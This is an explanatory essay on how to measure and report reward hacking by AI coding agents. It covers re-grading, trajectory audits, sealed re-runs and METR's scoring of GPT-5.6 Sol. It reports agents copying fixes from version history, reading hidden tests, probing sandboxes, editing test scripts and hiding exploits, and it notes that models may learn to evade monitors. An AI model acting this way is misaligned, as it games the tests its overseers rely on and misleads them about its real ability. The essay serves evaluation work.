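In this example the original grader was wrong 120 times. A developer who trained on its rewards would have rewarded 60 exploits and penalised 60 honest solutions. Counting the changes in each direction is enough to reveal these errors.

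Changes can also cancel between groups of tasks. If half the tasks have a gap of 6 points and the other half have a gap of −6, the overall gap is zero. Calculating the gap separately for each kind of task helps prevent this.

### Shortcuts that earned nothing

An agent may look for a shortcut, fail to find one, and then solve the task honestly. Both graders score the same honest solution, so the attempt does not affect the gap. If the agent also fails the task, both rewards are zero, so the gap is zero too. The 132 grader bypasses that *SWE-Marathon*'s defences blocked are examples of such failed attempts.

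In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked for such attempts in an environment with nothing to find. Gui had cut off the network, made the environment read-only, and removed every trace of later changes from the version history. Nine models each tried 20 tasks three times, with tasks taken from the large open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM.

Gui counted a search as reward hacking if the agent looked for information that postdated the task's starting point or contained the answer. Ordinary browsing of the version history and remembering a fix from training did not count. Searches were divided into three levels of severity by how far the agent went. The mildest was searching the version history for later changes, the next was searching the history's internal storage for discarded material, and the most severe was searching the rest of the machine or probing the limits of the sandbox.

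Nearly every model tried to take a shortcut, and only two of the 20 tasks had no attempts. More models tended to try on tasks where the models' results varied more. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash guessed from the setup that it was in a benchmark, searched repeatedly for the real fix, found nothing, and settled on its own plan. In another, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that the public project contained a fix and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a solution by analysing the code. Gui does not re-grade these runs, but failed attempts like these would not by themselves produce a gap.

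Some of the flagged behaviour may be innocent. Gui accepts that inspecting installed packages was ordinary engineering in one task, which concerns a fault in a build system. The same could be true of some searches for installed source files in other tasks. Gui also argues that the models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study doesn't compare models before and after such training, so it can't confirm the cause.

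Gui's result for Claude Opus 4.8 conflicts with Cursor's. Apart from the package search in the build task, the model made no attempts in Gui's environment, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's team found that the same model, at its maximum effort setting, retrieved fixes in most of its successful SWE-Bench Pro runs. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and software, and Gui's agents could not edit files or reach the web. The disagreement is a good reason not to generalise from either environment to the other.

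Failed attempts at shortcuts matter because the next environment may be less secure. They may also matter in training. If an agent looks for a shortcut, finds none, and then passes honestly, the usual training methods reward the whole trajectory, including the search.

The gap can also be zero because the agent didn't need the shortcut. After a failed run in *EvilGenie*, Gemini CLI removed the time limit from the testing script. Gabor and colleagues classified this as reward hacking, but the submitted program was correct and passed the original script too. They caught the edit by checking whether the agent had changed the test files.

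### What a grader's own record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that studying the original grader's verdicts, for instance by looking for suspicious patterns during training, cannot in general reveal false passes. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic grader supplies the reward.) They call every wrong answer that the grader accepts a "hack", whatever the model intended. They also assume that the grader accepts every correct answer.

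The proof compares two possible worlds with the same tasks, grader, starting model and random choices:

1. In world A, every answer that the grader accepts is correct. In world B, some of the accepted answers are wrong.
2. Training begins identically in both worlds. The model receives the same task and gives the same answer.
3. The grader returns the same verdict in both worlds, because its verdict depends on its own rules and not on whether the answer is really correct.
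4. The model therefore receives the same update, and the next step is identical too. Repeating the argument shows that the complete training records match.
5. A detector that uses only this record must give the same result in both worlds. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong in world A, and if it doesn't, it is wrong in world B.

The record in this proof contains every task, answer and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and anything someone could calculate from them, so neither better logging nor more attempts would help.

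Moya and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows some accepted answers are wrong still cannot be guaranteed to identify them from the record. For any accepted answer and any method of labelling it, there is a possible world in which the method is wrong at least half the time. They also prove that no adjustment to training based only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers.

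Detection is still impossible without the assumption about false failures, because dropping the assumption allows more possible worlds but doesn't rule out worlds A and B.

The theorem allows some monitors to succeed on some tasks, because anyone who knows what the task requires can rule out some of the possible worlds. Suppose a reviewer runs the sorting function on a list of 200 customers and half of them are missing from the output. The reviewer knows that sorting should not delete anyone, and this knowledge was not in the grader's verdicts.

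In one extreme case, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. Re-grading with a second grader that checked the same two digits would have shown a gap of zero, even though about 98% of the accepted answers were wrong.

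The researchers had deliberately taught the model to produce some hacks before this training, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises naturally. Moya and colleagues also tested how much correctness labels can help. When they checked accepted answers and used these labels to adjust training, 97.2% of the final answers were correct. Checking a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

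#### Extending the argument to two graders

Moya and colleagues consider only one grader, but their argument extends to two fixed graders. Suppose the record includes both graders' verdicts. In world A, every answer that both graders accept is correct, and in world B, some of those answers are wrong. The two worlds are otherwise the same. Neither grader has access to the truth, so each gives the same verdicts in world A as in world B, and the table of passes and failures and the gap are also the same.

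If neither grader has false failures, any answer that one of them rejects is wrong, so a dropped pass is always a false pass. An answer that both graders accept could still be right or wrong. If the graders do have false failures, an answer whose pass was dropped could also be right or wrong.

Adding a third fixed grader may reduce the number of answers that every grader accepts, but the remaining answers could still be wrong. Estimating how many are wrong requires assuming that the graders make independent errors, and the evidence on programs and model judges gives little support for that assumption.

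### Auditing trajectories that passed both graders

The most direct way to check for shortcuts when the gap is zero is to have someone read a random sample of the trajectories that passed both graders. The reviewer should check how the agent got its answer as well as whether the answer is right, because copied code may be fully correct. If the reviewer suspects that a program relies on a heuristic, running it on new kinds of input is often quicker than reading it.

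Finding no shortcuts in a small sample is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a share *s* of these trajectories contained shortcuts, the chance of seeing none in a sample of 50 would be (1 − *s*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *s* is 5.8%, so a clean sample of 50 still allows about 6% at 95% confidence:

| Trajectories read, none with a shortcut | Largest share still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
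| 300 | 1.0% |

In the earlier example, 600 trajectories passed both graders, so a clean sample of 50 would leave room for about 35 shortcuts among them.

These figures hold only if the reviewer notices every shortcut. A reviewer who notices only 70% of them and finds no shortcuts in 50 trajectories can rule out shares above about 8.3%, not 5.8%. The calculation also treats the trajectories as independent, so they should come from many different tasks.

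Evaluators may want to concentrate on suspicious trajectories, such as those in which the agent connected to an outside website. This finds examples efficiently, but finding no shortcuts in suspicious trajectories doesn't show how many the others contain. A remedy that Moya and colleagues describe for their training method also works here. Evaluators give every accepted answer a known chance of selection above zero, then divide each finding by that chance.

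Suppose an automatic scan flags 100 of the 600 trajectories, and a reviewer reads a random 50 of the flagged ones and a random 50 of the other 500. If 20 of the first group and one of the second contain shortcuts, dividing each count by the fraction read gives an estimate of 20/0.5 + 1/0.1 = 50 shortcuts in total. If the reviewer had missed the one unflagged case, the estimate would have been 40.

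### Using different kinds of grader

A second grader is most useful when it examines something that the first one ignores. These methods differ in what they can detect:

| What the agent did | More tests of output | Reading the trajectory | Sealed re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a correct answer | Pass it | Usually shows the copying | Helps to show whether the agent needed to copy |
| Wrote a heuristic that suits both suites | Catch it only with new kinds of input | May show it, if the reviewer understands the code | Usually no effect |
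| Looked for a shortcut and found nothing | Cannot detect it | Usually shows the search | Little or no effect on the score |

Re-grading with a different type of model may still repeat the original grader's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. A second company's decision model had correlated errors on six of the seven sets of graded items with ordered scores.

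The paper offers several possible reasons for this, including similar training, unstated scoring conventions and an overly literal reading of the criteria. Disagreement among the human raters may also have contributed, so some of the judges' "errors" could be reasonable opinions. The result may not apply to the whole class because it covers only two decision models.

Re-grading with different evidence is probably safer than re-grading with a different model. Two models that read the same final code may both miss a copied fix, because the copying isn't visible in the code. Running the program on new inputs, checking which files changed and reading the agent's commands each provide different information.

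### Interpreting a sealed re-run

Cursor's sealed environment closed the two routes its audit had found most often, although agents could still download packages from approved registries. The benchmark images Cursor used predated a change to SWE-bench that removes later history. Other benchmark builders now do similar cleaning in advance. Gui mentions SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which removes leftover history, hidden tests and leaks in the task's metadata.

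Opus 4.8 Max lost far fewer passes after sealing than the audit had flagged, because it could apparently solve many of those bugs unaided. If sealing affected only the flagged passes, the model would have earned about three-quarters of them anyway.

A sealed re-run can show little or no fall even when shortcuts are common, because an agent that looked up only fixes it could have written itself would lose almost nothing. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain takes this as a sign that older models cheat less, which may be right, but Jain reports an audit of trajectories only for Opus 4.8 Max, so Opus 4.6 could also have looked up fixes it didn't need.

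#### Closing one route may leave another open

A score can also hold up because the seal has failed. Luo and colleagues tested their repairs to three tasks with fresh attempts.

In one task from SWE-Bench Pro, an agent had copied the fix from the project's history. A settings field also identified the fix, but the software that runs the task ignored that field, so editing it would have looked like a repair but changed nothing. Luo and colleagues removed the fix from the environment the agent actually used, and new attempts then produced legitimate passes.

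In another SWE-Bench Pro task, the first repair blocked access to the protected material through the history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere on the machine. Replaying the old trajectory suggested that the repair had worked, but one of seven fresh attempts read the copy. After Luo and colleagues removed it, two models made another set of attempts. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the protected material.

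A few clean attempts are weak evidence that no other route exists. If each attempt still had a one-in-seven chance of finding protected material, four attempts would all miss it 54% of the time, and eight would all miss it 29% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the agents and the number of attempts they tested.

#### Sealing can make honest work harder

The remaining repair was to a task from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, in which the agent must reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot from its geometry files. Three models had passed by retrieving a published description. Each had found it in a different place, so Luo and colleagues blocked the external network instead of individual addresses. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine attempts, by Fable 5, passed.

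Much of this fall is probably due to losing access to the published description, but sealing the environment also removed a legitimate tool. In the successful attempt, Fable 5 tried to install a standard geometry library but couldn't because the network was off. It disclosed this and wrote its own program to read the files. Honest agents in the unsealed environment could have installed the library.

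Some of the failed attempts were nearly correct. One model's three attempts scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and the best got all 12 of the robot's links right and made a mistake in one joint. Counting only full passes hides the fact that this model could do nearly all of the task without copying.

An evaluator could separate the effect of losing the shortcut from the effect of losing the tool by adding the library to the sealed environment and running the agents again. If more attempts then pass, and reading the trajectories confirms that they passed without using a shortcut, the missing library probably caused part of the drop. Each task would need several attempts, since one extra pass could easily be luck.

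## Comparing gaps between models and reporting a finding

A developer who chooses the agent with the smaller gap could be choosing the one that cheats more. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 attempts. Agent A loses 100 passes on re-grading, and 15 of them are deliberate exploits. Agent B loses 40, and 30 of them are exploits. B's gap is less than half of A's, but B has twice as many exploits.

### Why gaps differ between models

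A stronger agent can have a smaller or larger gap than a weaker one. It makes fewer honest errors that the original tests miss, which may be why weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*. But it may also notice shortcuts that a weaker agent would overlook. On 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Opus 4.7 and the newer Fable 5 both passed, Luo and colleagues found 25 where only Fable 5 committed a violation and one where only Opus 4.7 did. They conclude that newer models find openings that earlier ones did not.

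The mix of tasks can also greatly change a model's hacking rate. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR study in which OpenAI's o3 model hacked 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. One possible reason is that agents could see the scoring function in RE-Bench. At those rates, o3's overall rate would be 15.6% if half of an evaluator's runs came from each set, but 3.7% if a tenth came from RE-Bench and the rest from HCAST.

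Two public trackers from late 2026 report different cheating rates for the same model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan measured 4.1% over 25 scenarios. The trackers also rank Grok and Gemini differently, though they may have tested different versions. CheatBench puts Grok (78%) slightly above Gemini (75%), while Gray Swan puts Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) above Grok 4.7 (50.9%). Opus 5.5 has a much lower rate than Grok or Gemini on both trackers, so a difference that large probably doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, but a difference of a few points easily could.

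A model's access to shortcuts depends on the software around it as well as on the task. In Luo and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro data, Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's ran in SWE-agent, so the similar peaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that the two models are equally inclined to cheat. Two models may also differ greatly under one prompt and hardly at all under another. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

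Models may also differ in how well they hide what they do. Mazeika warns that training can inadvertently teach a model to evade its monitors. A lower rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

To compare two agents fairly, an evaluator should run both on the same tasks with the same prompt, software and access. The same reviewers should then grade the trajectories by one standard, without knowing which agent produced each one. Even then, the result depends on which trajectories the evaluator counts.

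### How exploited tasks leave the denominator

A newer model's rate of shortcuts among passes excludes any task that the older model passed with a shortcut and the newer model failed without one. This excluded 12 tasks when Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5.

Suppose that an agent attempts ten tasks. It solves four honestly, passes four by a shortcut and fails two. Its new version takes the shortcut on only two of those four tasks. The new rate depends on whether the agent can solve the other two:

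| | Honest passes | Passes by shortcut | Failures | Shortcuts among passes | Shortcuts among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4/8 = 50% | 4/10 = 40% |
| New version, if it fails the other two | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2/6 = 33% | 2/10 = 20% |
| New version, if it solves the other two | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2/8 = 25% | 2/10 = 20% |

The new version takes half as many shortcuts either way, but the share of its passes that come from shortcuts is lower if it is also skilled enough to solve the two tasks honestly.

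Restricting the comparison to tasks that both versions passed can hide the improvement completely. If the new version fails the two tasks, six tasks remain that both versions passed, and each version used a shortcut on two of them. Both versions then have a shortcut rate of 33%, even though the new version has stopped exploiting half of the tasks the old one exploited.

A rate among all attempts avoids this problem, but the evaluator then has to read the failures too, because some may contain shortcuts that didn't work. If there are too many to read, the evaluator can at least report the number of passes beside the rate, so that readers can see whether that number changed.

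### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator who has found the exploits must still decide how to score them. In June 2026, this choice changed one estimate of a model's ability by a factor of more than twenty (METR 2026, *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*).

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to attempt it. It then runs the model six independent times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

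Before fitting the curve, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

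METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| How a cheating run counts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the model completes within the rules? |
| Not at all | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do in the runs where it did not cheat? |
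| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks on which it can earn a pass by any means? |

A smaller example shows why the rules give different results. Suppose a model makes 12 runs at tasks of one length, with three honest passes, three honest failures and six cheating runs that the grader accepted. Its success rate is 3/12 = 25% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 3/6 = 50% if the evaluator discards them, and 9/12 = 75% if the evaluator counts them as successes. Depending on the rule, tasks of this length would be too long for the model, exactly at its 50% horizon or well within it.

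Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve any task on which it cheated, but it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. That would make the 11.3-hour estimate too low. If reviewers missed some of the cheating, those runs counted as successes, which would make the estimate too high.

Discarding the runs is sound only if the remaining ones are typical, and they may not be, because a model could cheat mainly when it is stuck. In METR's data, discarding them also left no runs for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the data provide almost no upper limit.

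If cheating counts as success, the result reflects the weakness of the graders as well as the model's skill. That result may be useful for estimating how much reward the model could collect in a similar environment. But the result of 270 hours is also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with this task set unreliable.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. According to a January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons, the usual error bars are about a factor of two in each direction, far less than the difference these rules make. METR instead judged the model's ability from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models.

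Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update adds tasks that take people far longer, so the 16-hour limit applies to the earlier set. Evaluators can measure longer horizons with longer tasks, but they still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated.

### Completing the 1,000-trajectory example

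In the invented set of 1,000 trajectories, the gap was 10 points because the stricter grader withdrew 100 of the 700 original passes. A reviewer now reads all 100 dropped passes and sorts them by cause:

| Cause | Dropped passes | Share of the 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| False failure by the stricter grader | 35 | 3.5 points |
| Ambiguous task | 25 | 2.5 points |
| Honest error | 20 | 2.0 points |
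| Deliberate exploitation | 15 | 1.5 points |
| Unresolved | 5 | 0.5 points |

The largest cause of the gap is the stricter grader's 35 false failures. Correcting them would reduce the gap to 6.5 points. If the grader also accepted the agent's reasonable readings of the ambiguous tasks, the gap would fall to 4 points. Deliberate exploitation accounts for 1.5 points, or 2 points if all five unresolved cases turn out to be exploits.

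The reviewer also reads a random 150 of the 600 trajectories that passed both graders, and finds that six used a shortcut. That is 4% of the sample, which implies about 24 of the 600. The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 51. (Allowing for the fact that the sample covers a quarter of the group narrows it to about 12 to 46.)

So the trajectories that contributed nothing to the gap may contain more shortcuts than the 15 exploits in the gap, though the interval includes values below 15. The counts also use different standards, because the 15 exploits met the standard for deliberate exploitation, while the reviewer counted the six shortcuts whether or not the agent knew it was skipping the intended work.

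The evidence supports a finding like this:

> Re-grading 1,000 trajectories with the stricter grader lowered the mean reward from 0.70 to 0.60. 100 trajectories changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. A reviewer read all 100 and attributed 35 to mistakes by the stricter grader, 25 to ambiguous tasks, 20 to honest errors by the agent and 15 to deliberate exploitation, leaving 5 unresolved. In a random sample of 150 of the 600 trajectories that passed both graders, 6 used a shortcut, which implies about 24 in total (95% interval 11 to 51). The reviewer did not read the 300 trajectories that failed both graders. These results apply to this agent on these tasks, with this prompt and this level of access.

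#### Two overstatements

Saying "The agent cheated on 10% of its attempts" attributes the entire gap to cheating. The reviewer confirmed 15 deliberate exploits among the dropped passes and could not rule out five more, so the statement overstates the amount of cheating by at least a factor of five.

The opposite mistake is to write "The agent cheated on only 1.5% of its attempts, and its other passes were sound." The writer assumes that a trajectory is clean if both graders passed it, although the sample suggests that about 24 of those trajectories used a shortcut. This mistake may be harder to notice because the writer did review the dropped passes.

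A careful finding can also be overstated when others repeat it. METR wrote that its detected cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was higher than for any public model it had evaluated on its ReAct agent harness, the software that ran the model and its tools. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* ends with "more than any model before it". This omits three limits on METR's claim. Other models may have cheated undetected, METR also tests models that are not public, and the rate might have differed with other software.

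Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the three scoring rules clearly, but it also uses the 11.3-hour estimate to place the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The estimate's interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide for a confident ranking, and METR also has doubts about the estimate itself.

### Which claims the evidence permits

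| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A gap, with no review of the trajectories | The graders gave different average scores |
| The stricter grader fails a solution that is known to be correct | The stricter grader is wrong about that solution, and may account for some of the gap |
| A review finds wrong work among the dropped passes | The original grader rewarded wrong work, for whatever reason |
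| Adding a missing requirement to the instructions closes the gap | The agent can meet the requirement when told about it |
| A trajectory shows a mechanism, a knowing choice and relevance to the grade | The agent deliberately exploited this task |
| A gap of zero, with no review | The average scores match |
| No shortcuts in a random sample of trajectories that passed both graders | Shortcuts that this reviewer could recognise are probably rarer than a stated limit |
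| A lower score in a sealed re-run | The agent scores lower in the sealed environment, because it lost a shortcut, a legitimate tool or both |
| Two models have different gaps under different conditions | The gaps differ, for reasons that may have nothing to do with exploitation |
| Two models have different rates of confirmed exploitation on the same tasks, under the same conditions and standard | One model exploited these tasks more often, if the difference is larger than chance would explain |

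The claims in the table are deliberately narrow. An evaluator with several kinds of evidence can combine them, as in the finding about the 1,000 trajectories.

A reader can check such a finding only if the report includes enough detail. It should state:

- which model, settings, prompt and agent software the evaluator used, and whether the agent had access to the internet, the version history or the tests;
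- what each grader checks, how it combines test results, and whether the stricter one includes all the original tests;
- the number of trajectories in each of the four groups of passes and failures, so that readers can see new passes as well as withdrawn ones;
- the number of tasks and attempts per task, with an interval that allows for similar results within a task;
- the denominator of every percentage;
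- how the evaluator checked the stricter grader for false failures, and what the check found;
- how many dropped passes the reviewers read, how they chose them, what standards they used for ambiguity and deliberate exploitation, and how many cases they could not resolve;
- how many trajectories that passed both graders the reviewers read, and how many of those used a shortcut;
- how the score treats runs with confirmed exploits, and what it would be under the other two rules;
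- who could review or block the report before publication.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the last item. In it, METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and says it did not change any conclusions as a result of their review.
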